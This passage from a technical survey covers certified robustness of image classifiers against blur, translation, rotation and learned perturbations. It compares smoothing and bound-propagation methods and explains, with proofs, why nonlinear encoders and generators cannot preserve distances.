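### Blur and translation

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and the weights follow a bell curve. Blurring with variance α and then β is the same as blurring once with variance α + β, so blur is additive in the variance. (On a pixel grid this holds only approximately if the software samples the bell curve at pixel centres.)

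An attacker can only add blur, so the noise can be one-sided too. If β follows an exponential distribution with mean μ, the argument for Laplace noise in the previous section carries over, and the label stays the same as long as

α < μ·ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))).

With p_A = 0.99, the certified radius is 3.9μ, compared with 2.33μ for Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues certify 51.6% of images against every blur with variance up to 36, which is a blur width of 6 pixels. At p_A = 0.99, certifying that range requires smoothing with blurs whose mean variance is 9.2, or a width of about 3 pixels.

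They also treat whole-pixel translation as additive when reflected pixels fill the gap at the edge, which is wrong if taken literally. Shifting the row 1, 2, 3, 4 one place to the right pushes the 4 out of the frame, and shifting back fills the gap with a reflected value instead of the 4. Translation composes exactly if pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. For other kinds of padding, checking every shift is safer, and this is possible because there are finitely many.

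### Combinations without a convenient formula

Combining several resolvable transformations usually gives a resolvable transformation, but the exact radius may be hard to derive. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) calculates the radius numerically instead.

Let h(β) be the smoothed probability of the correct label after a transformation with parameter β. The method bounds how fast h can change with β by the product of a function of h and a function of β. It then adds up the largest possible fall in h along a path from the unchanged image to the target parameter. If h cannot fall to one half, the label is constant along the path. For additive transformations with Gaussian noise, this gives the usual radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

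On ImageNet, General Lipschitz certifies 66% of images for gamma values from 1 to 2, compared with 54% for an earlier smoothing method by Muravev and Petiushko. It certifies 46% for brightness shifts up to 0.2 combined with translations up to 56 pixels, compared with 2% for TSS. For contrast changes of up to 20% combined with translations up to 25 pixels, it certifies only 9%, because the classifier often assigns the correct label to fewer than half of the noisy copies.

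The two bounding functions come from random samples and interpolation on a grid. Korzh and colleagues show that they barely change as the number of samples grows, but this doesn't prove that they are upper bounds. The stated failure probability of 0.1% covers only the estimate of the vote.

### Why rotations do not compose

Rotating a continuous picture by one angle and then another is the same as rotating it once by their sum. A digital image has pixels on a grid, and a rotated grid no longer lines up with the original, so software fills each new pixel by interpolation, usually with a weighted average of the four nearest old pixels.

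A shift by half a pixel shows the problem in one dimension. Take the row

0, 0, 1, 0, 0.

Shifting the pixel row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 right by half a pixel with linear interpolation gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. Shifting it back gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0. The two shifts add up to zero, but the result is at an l_2 distance of 0.61 from the original row. If the row alternates between 0 and 1, a half-pixel shift erases the pattern by turning every value except those at the ends into 0.5.

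Rotating an image by 15 degrees twice therefore gives a different image from rotating it once by 30 degrees. Rounding to 8 bits adds further error, and the corners can leave the frame. If an attacker rotates x by α, the smoothed classifier takes its vote over twice-interpolated images that were not part of the vote at x, so the proof above no longer applies.

This also affects what a certificate can establish about an image received from an attacker. If the received image x′ lies within an l_2 distance r of the original x, then x lies within r of x′, so a certificate of radius r computed at x′ also covers x. Fischer and colleagues point out that this symmetry fails for rotations. Rotating x′ back does not recover x, so even a proof that every rotation of x′ has the same label doesn't establish the label of x.

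### Absorbing the interpolation error

Fischer and colleagues repair the proof by smoothing twice. Write T_β for rotation by β including interpolation, and define the error

ε = T_β(T_γ(x)) − T_{β+γ}(x).

Suppose this error never has an l_2 length above E. The method then works as follows:

1. Rotate the received image by many random angles.
2. Classify each rotated copy with an inner classifier, itself smoothed with pixel noise, and require an l_2 radius of at least E.
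3. Take the majority vote over the angles and compute the usual radius, now in degrees.

The inner classifier gives the same label to the twice-rotated image and the once-rotated one because they are at most E apart, so rotations compose as far as its labels are concerned. If the bound E fails with probability ρ over the random angles, the method subtracts ρ from p_A before computing the radius.

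The method takes a lot of computation because every angle needs its own set of noisy copies. On MNIST, using 10,000 copies for each of 200 angles requires two million runs of the network.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how E is obtained, and Fischer and colleagues offer three versions.

The heuristic version ignores the error and skips the inner smoothing. It provides no guarantee, but on ImageNet it raised accuracy against the worst of 100 random rotations of up to 30 degrees from 56% to 76%.

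The distributional version estimates E from data. If E is estimated from the training images, the guarantee holds with probability q_E for a new image from the same distribution. Estimating E separately for each test image gives smaller errors and better results, but the user can learn only what share of future images to expect the classifier to handle. This approach cannot certify a particular image that may already be rotated.

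The individual version does certify the image received. The original is unknown, so the method computes an interval for each pixel that covers every original that could have produced x′ by an allowed rotation. Each received pixel is a weighted average of four original ones. Because three of them must lie between 0 and 1, the received value limits the fourth, and combining the limits from all received pixels narrows the intervals. In one worked example, a pixel's range shrinks from [0, 1] to [0.73, 1]. The method then bounds the interpolation error over all remaining originals. For 81% of MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10 degrees, it proved that the label matched the original's.

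The distributional results for rotations up to 30 degrees are 85% certified accuracy on MNIST, 25% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, each with q_E = 0.99. They come from a corrected version of the paper, published after Li and colleagues pointed out a bug in the code. On ImageNet, maximising the error over all attack angles was too slow, so the researchers tried ten random angles per image, which means that certificate formally holds only against random rotations.

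### Covering the rotated images with balls

Li and colleagues certify rotations without using composition. As the angle varies, the rotated versions of x trace a curve in pixel space. A classifier smoothed with pixel noise alone has a certified l_2 ball around each point on that curve. If the balls cover the curve and all have the same label, the classifier gives that label at every angle.

For an interval S of angles, TSS picks N evenly spaced angles α₁, …, α_N and certifies the image at each. Let R be the smallest of the N radii, and let

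M_S = max over α in S of min over i of ‖φ(x, α) − φ(x, αᵢ)‖₂.

M_S is the largest distance from any rotated image to the nearest sampled one. If M_S < R, the certificate covers the whole interval.

The difficult part is proving an upper bound on M_S, since checking more angles can only give a lower bound. TSS divides each gap between neighbouring sampled angles into small steps. It computes the squared distance at every step, then adds an allowance for what could happen in between:

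M_i = ½·max over j of min{g_i(γ_j) + g_i(γ_{j+1}), g_{i+1}(γ_j) + g_{i+1}(γ_{j+1})} + L·s.

Here g_i is the squared distance to the image at αᵢ, the γ_j are the angles at the steps, s is the step size and L is a Lipschitz constant for the squared distance. The largest M_i is an upper bound on M_S². To find L, TSS adds up a bound for each pixel. This bound grows with the pixel's distance from the centre and with the contrast along its path, because pixels near the edge move fastest and a pixel's value does not change as it crosses a uniform area. TSS blacks out everything beyond the largest centred circle that fits in the image, so no corner enters or leaves the picture.

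The small steps only require rotating images, which takes little compute. The smoothed classifier takes much more, but it runs only at the N main angles. On CIFAR-10, computing the bound with 556 angles and 200 points in each gap took under 2 seconds per image.

TSS can also reduce M_S by sampling more angles. If 556 angles span 60 degrees, no rotation is more than 0.054 degrees from a sampled one, and a pixel at the edge of a 32 × 32 image moves about 0.015 of a pixel width over that angle. Sampling more angles does not reduce the interpolation error E in Fischer and colleagues' method, because E comes from interpolating twice. This probably explains much of the difference in results. For rotations up to 30 degrees, TSS certifies 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and 30.4% on ImageNet.

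Each of the N radii is a statistical estimate, so the permitted failure probability must be divided among them. If each of 556 estimates could fail with probability 0.1%, the bound on the probability that at least one fails would be 56%. Fischer and colleagues divide the permitted probability across the sampled angles, and anyone judging a certificate of either kind should check for the same division.

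TSS computes its certificate from the original image. A deployed system that receives an already rotated image cannot compute the certificate for the original, so the guarantee is distributional.

Certified accuracy is also a poor measure of whether smoothing improves accuracy under known attacks. For size changes of up to 30% on ImageNet, TSS certifies 26.4% of images and keeps 36.4% accuracy under the strongest attack tested, while the undefended network keeps 49.8%. The smoothed classifier has clearly lost accuracy in exchange for its guarantee, although the undefended network has no guarantee and a better attack might lower its accuracy.

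### A learned transformation that composes

Some transformations have no convenient formula. Zoom blur, for example, imitates a camera zooming during the exposure, and pixelation replaces blocks of pixels with single colours. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a neural network to imitate such a transformation and design it so that smoothing can handle it. The network has the form

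τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

F₂ encodes the image, F₁ encodes the parameter θ, and H turns the sum of the two codes into the transformed image. Changing θ therefore adds a vector to the summed code.

This alone does not make two transformations compose, because the second one has to encode the output of the first. Let y_ξ be the image after an attack with parameter ξ, and let F₁ be linear with matrix A₁. If F₂(y_ξ) changes with ξ at exactly the rate A₁, the attack moves the code in the same way as the parameter noise does. GSmooth treats any difference between these rates as a residual and covers it with extra Gaussian noise added to the code. With noise σ₁ on the parameter and σ₂ on the code, the radius is Φ⁻¹(p_A)/M*, where

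M* = max over ξ of √(1/σ₁² + ‖∂F₂(y_ξ)/∂ξ − A₁‖²/σ₂²).

Without a residual, the radius is the usual σ₁Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is 1.16 for σ₁ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99. If the residual reaches 0.4 and σ₂ = 0.2, M* rises from 2 to 2.83 and the radius falls to 0.82.

The imitation network is also imperfect, so Hao and colleagues replace the radius R with R(1 − Aε). Here ε is an upper bound on the l_2 distance between the network's output and the real transformation's, and A depends on the imitation network but not on the classifier.

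Both corrections need proved bounds. Hao and colleagues find M* by numerical search, which may miss the true maximum and so make the radius too large. The limit ε must hold at every parameter value, not only those tested. The reported GSmooth figures are therefore best read as estimates of certified accuracy.

| Transformation | TSS, ImageNet | TSS, CIFAR-10 | GSmooth, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
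| Gaussian blur, variance up to 36 (ImageNet) or 16 (CIFAR-10) | 51.6% | 63.6% | 67.4% |
| Translation, up to 100 or 20 pixels | 50.0% | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% | 61.4% | 82.4% | 82.5% |
| Rotation, ±10° | not reported | 70.6% | 65.6% |
| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4% | 63.6% | not reported |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4% | 58.8% | 54.3% |
| Zoom blur, parameter up to 0.5 | not covered | not covered | 44.6% |
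| Pixelation, parameter up to 0.5 | not covered | not covered | 45.3% |
| Defocus blur, parameter up to 5 | not covered | not covered | 25.0% |

GSmooth does slightly worse than TSS on rotation and scaling, where TSS has a bound designed for the transformation. Unlike TSS, GSmooth also handles the transformations in the last three rows.

Hao and colleagues report no ImageNet results for GSmooth, but Korzh and colleagues list it at 67% for brightness shifts up to 0.4, 45% for translations up to 56 pixels and 0% for Gaussian blur. Korzh and colleagues also list it at 0% for blur on CIFAR-10, where Hao and colleagues report 67.4%, so the two papers probably tested blur under different settings.

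### Encoding the transformation before the network

Bound propagation can also start from an interval of parameters. How the transformations compose doesn't matter, because the verifier only has to enclose all the images that one application can produce.

The easiest case is a transformation whose pixel values depend linearly on the parameter. Brückner and Lomuscio model camera shake this way, using a blur kernel, which is a small grid of weights for averaging neighbouring pixels. For a diagonal shake three pixels long, the kernel depends on a strength z between 0 and 1. The centre pixel has weight 1 − 2z/3 and its two diagonal neighbours each have weight z/3, so z = 0 leaves the image unchanged and z = 1 gives all three pixels a weight of one third.

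If a pixel has value 0.9 and its diagonal neighbours are 0.3 and 0.6, its blurred value is

0.9·(1 − 2z/3) + (0.3 + 0.6)·z/3 = 0.9 − 0.3z.

Every pixel has an expression of this kind, so a linear layer in front of the network can produce all the blurred images from the single input z. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the interval for z and verifies each part separately.

The researchers tested a network with 11.7 million parameters on 50 CIFAR-10 images that it classified correctly. With a three-pixel shake kernel at any strength up to full, they certified 40 images and found counterexamples for the other 10. With a nine-pixel kernel, they certified 17 and found counterexamples for the other 33. An earlier method, which lets each pixel vary independently between the lowest and highest values nearby, certified none of the images even with the smallest kernel.

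The set is a straight line between the sharp image and one blurred image. At z = 0.5 it contains an equal mixture of the two, which differs from the blur produced by a shake half as long. A certificate for the nine-pixel kernel therefore doesn't cover a five-pixel shake, which has to be verified separately.

Rotation is harder because each pixel value follows a curve as the angle changes, with a kink whenever the pixel's source point crosses into a new grid cell. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) encloses each curve between two straight lines. Its system, DeepG, fits the lines to sampled angles, then bounds how far the true curve could cross them and moves them outward by that amount. The verifier uses the lines as its description of the input. The method works for any composition of transformations because it encloses the final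 pixel values.

In Li and colleagues' comparison, DeepG certifies 62.5% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations up to 10 degrees, but only 10.6% for rotations up to 30 degrees. TSS certifies 63.6% for rotations up to 30 degrees. Neither this comparison nor the one by Fischer and colleagues includes a DeepG result on ImageNet, and the latter notes that DeepG does not scale to networks as large as those used for ImageNet.

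Much of the work goes into describing the set of transformed images before the verifier reaches the network. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2023) identifies this step as the main bottleneck in earlier geometric verifiers and introduces a faster verifier that can run during training. In *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA tightened the line-fitting and the bounds on its error, and moved the computation to graphics processors. Their open-source tool, Super-DeepG, handles rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, and is more precise and faster than earlier methods.

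### Models that ignore rotation

If a classifier's label never changes under rotation, there is no need to limit the angle. Schuchardt and Günnemann's invariance-aware certificates, which the second section applied to translations of point clouds, also work for rotations. Suppose a rotation-invariant classifier has a certified l_2 radius r at a cloud X. The certificate then covers every cloud X′ for which

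min over rotations Q of ‖X′Q − X‖₂ < r.

Some rotated copy of X′ then lies inside the certified ball, and X′ has the same label as that copy.

For example, suppose 100 points each lie 0.5 from a vertical axis. A quarter turn around the axis moves every point by 0.71, for a total l_2 length of 7.1, about six times the running radius of 1.16. The certificate covers this turn, or any other, combined with a further displacement of the points whose total l_2 length is below 1.16. To check whether a given X′ is in the set, one can compute the best rotation directly from a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation.

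This works for point clouds because rotating coordinates requires no interpolation. On a square pixel grid, only quarter turns are exact, since they only rearrange the pixels. Averaging a network's scores over the four orientations makes it exactly invariant to those turns, and pixel smoothing preserves the invariance. Rotation by other angles introduces interpolation error, so certification requires one of the methods above.

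As with projection, the certificate can cover changes that should alter the label. For example, a classifier whose prediction never changes under a half turn cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9.

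## Why nonlinear maps cannot preserve straight-line distance

Orthogonal transforms leave a certified l_2 radius unchanged because they preserve the l_2 distance between every pair of inputs. No nonlinear generator or encoder can preserve all of these distances, because a map between Euclidean spaces that does so must be affine, with the form T(x) = Wx + b for a fixed matrix W and vector b.

### The midpoint proof

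Suppose ‖T(x) − T(y)‖ = ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs. Take two inputs a and b at distance d, and let c be their midpoint. Then T(c) is d/2 away from both T(a) and T(b), which are themselves d apart. The balls of radius d/2 around T(a) and T(b) touch at exactly one point, halfway between them, so

T((a + b)/2) = (T(a) + T(b))/2.

Now let S(x) = T(x) − T(0). S also sends midpoints to midpoints, and S(0) = 0. Taking the midpoint of x and 0 gives S(x/2) = S(x)/2. Therefore

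S(x + y) = 2·S((x + y)/2) = S(x) + S(y).

S is continuous because it preserves distances, and a continuous additive map is linear. So S(x) = Wx for some matrix W with WᵀW = I, and T is affine.

A map that multiplies every distance by the same constant is also affine, because dividing the map by that constant gives an isometry. So for any nonlinear map, the best lower constant m is strictly less than the best upper constant L.

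A map that preserves all distances within even a limited set of images agrees with an affine map on that set. For any two difference vectors u and v, 2u·v = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − ‖u − v‖², so preserving the distances also preserves the angles.

The proof depends on the l_2 norm, because balls in other norms can touch along a whole face. The curve t → (t, sin t) is an isometry under the l_∞ norm on the output, since sin t never changes faster than t. Mazur and Ulam proved in 1932 that an isometry is affine in any norm if it reaches every point of the target space, which this curve does not.

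Nica (2013), in *The Mazur-Ulam theorem*, gives a short proof that a surjective isometry T preserves midpoints. Suppose T sends the midpoint of a and b to a point at distance e from the midpoint of T(a) and T(b). Applying T, reflecting through the midpoint of T(a) and T(b), and then applying the inverse of T gives an isometry that swaps a and b and moves their midpoint by 2e. Repeating the construction doubles this distance each time, but it can never exceed half the distance between a and b, so e = 0. The argument requires T to be surjective because it uses an inverse defined on the whole target space. Hatori (2009), in *A local Mazur-Ulam theorem*, extends the result to isometries between open regions, if the first region has a centre joined to every other point by a straight segment inside the region.

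The Mazur–Ulam theorem does not rule out a nonlinear l_∞ isometry, because a generator never reaches every possible image. Such an isometry would still be tightly constrained. For every pair of codes, some pixel would have to change by the full distance between them, and pixel values only run from 0 to 1.

### An arc that is exact only along its length

A nonlinear map can still preserve length along a curve, as the circle from the second section shows. Let G(z) = (cos z, sin z). Its derivative, (−sin z, cos z), always has length 1, so if two codes are s apart, the arc between their images has length s. The straight-line distance between the images is the length of the chord, 2 sin(s/2).

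| Distance between the codes | Length along the circle | Straight-line distance | m on a range of this width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 1.57 (quarter turn) | 1.57 | 1.41 | 0.90 |
| 3.14 (half turn) | 3.14 | 2.00 | 0.64 |
| 4.71 (three quarters) | 4.71 | 1.41 | 0.30 |
| 6.28 (full turn) | 6.28 | 0 | 0 |

The upper constant is 1 in every row, because a straight line is never longer than a path between the same points. So if a generator preserves path lengths, a classifier's certified radius of 1.16 on images covers all codes within 1.16. Carrying a certificate from codes to images requires m. On the half turn, a code radius of 1.16 covers the generated points within 0.64 × 1.16 = 0.74. (A direct calculation for this curve gives 1.10.)

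Preserving path lengths exactly does not guarantee a lower bound on m. *Isometric Autoencoders* (Gropp, Atzmon and Lipman, 2020) cites the Nash–Kuiper theorem, under which path-preserving maps can come arbitrarily close to any map that never lengthens distances, if the output has at least one more dimension than the input. Shrinking a whole latent region almost to a point never lengthens distances, so a path-preserving generator can crumple that region into a tiny ball, where codes that are far apart produce images that are close together.

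### Curvature and path length

Any smooth curve traced without stopping can be parametrized by its length, as the circle was, but the same is not always possible for surfaces. On a sphere of radius 1, the points at path distance 1 from the north pole form a circle of length 2π sin 1 ≈ 5.29. In a flat plane, a circle of radius 1 has length 2π ≈ 6.28. A smooth map from the plane to the sphere that preserved path lengths would have to carry the flat circle onto the shorter one without changing its length, which is impossible.

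Gauss's Theorema Egregium gives the general result that path lengths within a surface determine its intrinsic curvature. A cylinder has no intrinsic curvature, since flat paper can be rolled into one without stretching, but a sphere does. Lee (2023) concludes in *A Geometric Perspective on Autoencoders* that a generator can preserve path lengths from a flat latent space only if the surface it produces has zero intrinsic curvature everywhere. For the same reason, no flat map of the Earth can preserve all distances. The Mercator projection preserves angles but distorts areas, and some other projections do the reverse.

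Gauss's theorem is compatible with the argument of Gropp and colleagues, based on the Nash–Kuiper theorem, that requiring an isometry does not limit what a generator can express. A map that preserves path lengths can follow a sphere to within any tolerance, but only by adding ever finer wrinkles. Gauss's theorem does not cover the wrinkled surface because it applies only to surfaces smooth enough to have a well-defined curvature.

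An encoder can accommodate curvature by using extra latent dimensions. *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025) examines a nearly isometric encoder for pictures of a rotated toy cow. Three numbers describe each rotation, but the encoder spreads the codes over six dimensions. The codes form a curved surface inside the latent space, so a latent ball around one of them also contains codes that correspond to no view of the cow.

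### Autoencoders trained towards an isometry

An autoencoder consists of an encoder that compresses an image into a code and a generator that rebuilds the image from it. Gropp and colleagues add two penalties to the usual reconstruction error. Let J be the generator's Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives that describes its effect on very small steps. The first penalty is the average of

(‖J(z)u‖ − 1)²

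over random codes z and random directions u of length 1. It is zero when the generator neither stretches nor shrinks small steps. The encoder has to discard dimensions and so cannot be an isometry. The second penalty instead pushes it towards moving each image to the nearest generated one and reading off the code.

The researchers tested the method on three surfaces in three-dimensional space. They laid a fine grid over the codes and computed the ratio between each grid edge's lengths before and after applying the generator, scaling the ratios to average 1. The standard deviation of the ratios was 0.03 for an S-shaped sheet, 0.02 for a "Swiss roll" (a sheet rolled into a spiral), and 0.07 for part of a sphere, whose curvature rules out an exact match. For ordinary autoencoders, it was between 1.29 and 1.85.

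These results are excellent for path length, but the grid edges are short. Neighbouring layers of a Swiss roll lie close together even though their codes are far apart, so m for the whole roll is much lower than 0.98.

Recent papers use "isometric" in the same sense. *PCAE* (2026) defines it as equality between path length on the data surface and straight-line distance between codes. *LEGO* (2026), which searches a latent space of humanoid robot designs, uses a penalty that pushes JᵀJ towards a multiple of the identity, so that all small steps stretch by the same factor. Lee also describes this penalty and notes that even zero average distortion makes the generator an isometry only in the regions from which codes are sampled. A certificate also has to hold at codes that training rarely or never sampled.

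Published distortion figures can leave out the worst cases. *Geometry-Preserving Encoder/Decoder in Latent Generative Models* (2025) reports the 95th percentile of the distortion measured over pairs of images. This is a sensible way to compare encoders, but a proof needs a bound that also holds for the remaining 5%.

Taking a constant from the Jacobian at a single image is no safer. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) measured how far one can move from an image before the linear approximation Jδ is off by 10%. For trained image encoders, the limit was below one grey level out of 255, and typically below the rounding error of an 8-bit image. A constant that holds over a region requires a bound on the Jacobian throughout that region.

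### Fewer dimensions force collisions

For an encoder that reduces the number of dimensions, no training method can make m positive over all inputs. Let E be any continuous encoder from n numbers to k, with k < n. Pick a centre x, a radius R and k + 1 perpendicular directions. The points at distance R from x in those directions form a k-dimensional sphere. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, every continuous map from such a sphere to k numbers takes the same value at some pair of opposite points. So there is a vector u of length 1 with

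E(x + Ru) = E(x − Ru).

These two inputs are 2R apart and have the same code. R can be any size, so m = 0.

The theorem is easy to check for k = 1. As a point x moves halfway round a circle from p to −p, the difference E(x) − E(−x) changes sign, so it must be zero somewhere on the way. *The Brouwer fixed point theorem and the Borsuk–Ulam theorem* (2012) sketches a proof for higher dimensions.

Images that are far apart can still share a code when pixel values are limited to between 0 and 1. The encoder in *Geometry-Preserving Encoder/Decoder in Latent Generative Models* turns 3,072 pixel values into 25 numbers. If we divide the pixel values into 26 groups of at least 118 each and give every value in a group the same level, the possible images form a 26-dimensional cube, whose surface is topologically a 25-dimensional sphere. Some pair of opposite points on that surface must share a code.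 At least one group is all 0 in one of these images and all 1 in the other, so the images are at least √118 ≈ 10.9 apart, more than nine times the running radius of 1.16.

Blocky patterns of this kind are unlikely to occur in practice. *Autoencoding Dynamics* (Kvalheim and Sontag, 2025) applies the same argument to the data surface itself. If the surface has more dimensions than the code, every patch of it contains pairs of different images with the same code. The generator produces the same output for both images in a pair, so its error on at least one of them is at least half the distance between them.

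When the dimensions match, an autoencoder must still make errors on a closed surface such as a sphere, but Kvalheim and Sontag prove that it can be perfect on all but an arbitrarily small part of the surface. For example, suppose an encoder maps 99% of a circle to a line without distortion. Over the remaining 1%, its codes must go back across the whole range, which stretches distances by a factor of 99, and every code along the way already belongs to another angle. The average reconstruction error of such an autoencoder can be close to zero, so a low training error is no evidence that m is positive.

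### Collisions that change the class

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that collisions also occur between images with different meanings. On MNIST and ImageNet, they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's hidden activations. They attributed this partly to the standard cross-entropy training loss, which does too little to make a network use everything that distinguishes the classes.

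A certificate for all inputs whose features are close to those of the original can therefore cover images of other classes. Training for robustness in pixel space can worsen this problem. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* found that classifiers trained to resist l_p attacks were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the true class but not the prediction.

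A search can find collisions. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) presents a gradient-free method that moves an image as far as possible from a reference while holding one network unit's activation nearly constant. A similar search that holds the whole feature vector nearly constant could refute a claimed value of m.

### Invertible networks with almost no lower constant

Invertible networks have as many outputs as inputs, so the Borsuk–Ulam argument does not apply, but they can still shrink some distances almost to nothing. Many consist of coupling blocks, which split the input into two parts, x₁ and x₂, and change only x₂. An additive block replaces x₂ with x₂ + t(x₁), and its inverse subtracts t(x₁). An affine block replaces x₂ with x₂·g(x₁) + t(x₁), and its inverse subtracts t(x₁) and then divides by g(x₁). Despite its name, an affine block need not be an affine map, because g and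 t can be nonlinear. If g is 0.1 in each of ten consecutive blocks, they shrink differences in x₂ by a factor of ten billion, and 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits, cannot recover x₂.

*Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol et al., 2020) proves that additive blocks and their inverses have finite Lipschitz constants over all inputs if t is Lipschitz. Affine blocks and their inverses have finite constants only over a bounded range of inputs, because a change in x₁ alters the output in proportion to x₂, which can be arbitrarily large.

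They then trained invertible classifiers on CIFAR-10 and measured the largest and smallest factors by which the networks stretched small steps:

| Blocks | Penalty during training | Test accuracy | Smallest factor | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | none | 89.7% | 0.061 | 4,400 |
| Affine | none | 89.1% | 0.0000000000019 | 1,700 |
| Affine | on stretching in both directions | 89.5% | 0.096 | 15 |

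Measuring accuracy does not reveal the problem. With the factor in the second row, a pixel radius of 1.16 converts to a feature radius of about two trillionths. The penalty raises the feature radius to 0.11 and adds about 26% more computation in training. However, 0.11 is an estimate, because the factors come from measurements at particular inputs.

The risk is even greater for inputs unlike the training data. Behrmann and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10-trained version of Glow, an invertible image generator with affine blocks. It reconstructed CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, but its inverse overflowed for 37% of texture photographs and every image of random noise. The Residual Flow, a competing design, did not overflow on any of the datasets.

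### Fixing the constants limits the fit

A Residual Flow has proved constants in both directions. Each block outputs x + g(x), where g has a Lipschitz constant κ below 1, so the block multiplies distances by at least 1 − κ and at most 1 + κ. As Vérine, Negrevergne and colleagues (2021), in *On the expressivity of bi-Lipschitz normalizing flows*, point out, N blocks then have m of at least (1 − κ)^N and L of at most (1 + κ)^N. For ten blocks and a pixel radius of 1.16:

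- κ = 0.1 gives m = 0.35 and a converted radius of 0.40;
- κ = 0.5 gives m = 0.00098 and a converted radius of 0.0011;
- κ = 0.9 gives m = 10⁻¹⁰, which is useless.

Keeping every block close to the identity keeps the converted radius reasonably large but limits the distributions the network can model. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns data into codes with a standard Gaussian distribution, and its inverse generates new data. Suppose the data are single numbers in two equal groups, with nothing between −1 and 1, and the inverse sends code 0 to the middle of the gap. The inverse stretches distances by at most 1/m, so it sends every code within m of 0 into the gap. At least 68% of the generated numbers therefore fall in the gap if m = 1, and at least 8% if m = 0.1. To get below 1%, m must be about 0.0125 or less, which reduces a radius of 1.16 to at most about 0.0145.

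Vérine and colleagues prove lower bounds of this kind in any dimension, both for sparse regions, which require a small m, and for dense ones, which require a large L. *Expressivity of Bi-Lipschitz Normalizing Flows* (Schönlieb and Iske, 2026) shows that these limits come from fixing the constants in advance. If m may shrink and L may grow as the required accuracy rises, bi-Lipschitz flows can approximate any probability density arbitrarily closely in L¹ distance (total absolute difference). The result proves that suitable maps exist but doesn't show that training will find them. When the data fall into well-separated groups, certification therefore involves choosing between a good fit and a large guaranteed m.

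### Constants that remain usable

The failures above mostly concern the lower constant. Transferring a certificate from an encoder's features to its inputs, or from generated images to codes, requires only an upper constant, and networks can be designed to have a proven one. The network of Hu and colleagues alternates orthogonal layers with a nonlinear step based on the absolute value. The absolute value maps 3 and −3 to the same output, so m = 0, but it never increases a distance, and the network's certificates hold with L = 1. For generators, the latent-segment proof of Yuan and colleagues requires neither constant.

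For an affine map, L and m are exactly the largest and smallest singular values of W, whatever the input. But requiring the map to preserve every distance may leave little freedom in choosing it. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges and a kernel small compared with the image preserves every distance only if the kernel has just one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can shift the image or reverse its sign, but it cannot blur or sharpen it.

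A nonlinear map may have a positive lower constant m on a bounded region. *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (2023) uses exact optimisation to study invertibility on such regions, where a positive m guarantees that no two inputs have the same output. The certificate must then specify the region. For example, suppose the inputs are angles, each represented by its point on the circle, and the region is a chosen half turn. An input radius of 1.16 covers every angle in that region whose point lies within 0.74 of the original's. Adding a full turn to the original angle gives the same point, but the certificate does not cover the new angle because it lies outside the region.

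## Perturbation sets produced by a generative model

No formula describes fog, a turned head or a half-closed eye, but a generative model can learn to draw them from photographs. Let z be the code that an encoder assigns to an image x. The perturbation set is then

{G(z + ζ) : ‖ζ‖ ≤ ρ},

which contains every image that the generator G makes from a code within ρ of z. A certificate for this set proves that f∘G, the generator followed by the classifier, gives the same label to all those codes. The proof treats f∘G as a single function and needs neither of G's distortion constants, so the distortion that every nonlinear generator must have does not weaken it.

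### Certifying the generator and classifier together

Latent smoothing adds Gaussian noise η to the code z, classifies each image G(z + η) with f, and takes the majority vote. Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies because f∘G is a classifier whose inputs are codes. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the vote has the same winner for every code within 1.16 of z.

This certificate applies to a classifier that takes a code as input, but a deployed system usually receives an image and must encode it first. Suppose an attacker submits the image G(z + ζ) and the encoder returns a code w. The guarantee holds if w is within 1.16 of z. A small ζ does not ensure this, because encoders don't invert generators exactly. A complete proof must therefore also bound the encoder's error on generated images.

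Bound propagation avoids this problem. The verifier treats G and f as one long network and starts from a set of codes. If it succeeds, f itself gives the same label to every image in the generated set, and the deployed system never has to compute a code. However, the bounds are looser because they have to pass through the generator's layers as well as the classifier's.

### Learning a set from pairs of images

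*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) trains the generator on pairs consisting of an original image x and a changed version x̃, such as the same picture in fog. The generator g(z, x) takes both a latent code z and the original image as input. It only has to model the change, so its images lack the blur that images from variational autoencoders often have.

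The model is a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three networks:

1. The prior network receives x and outputs the mean μ(x) and standard deviations σ(x) of a Gaussian distribution over codes.
2. The encoder receives both x and x̃ and outputs a second Gaussian, concentrated on codes that describe this particular change.
3. The generator receives x and a code drawn from the encoder's Gaussian, and tries to reproduce x̃.

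Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the difference between the two Gaussians. The perturbation set for x contains every g(z, x) with z = μ(x) + σ(x)·u and ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε, so ε is measured in standard deviations of the prior. Wong and Kolter choose the smallest ε that contains the encoder's mean code for every pair in a validation set.

The learned set must have two properties. The "necessary subset" property requires the set to contain an image close to the real x̃. The "sufficient likelihood" property requires the model to assign a high probability to x̃ when codes are drawn at random from the ball. Robustness depends on the first property because an attacker can choose any code. The second matters for generating extra training images.

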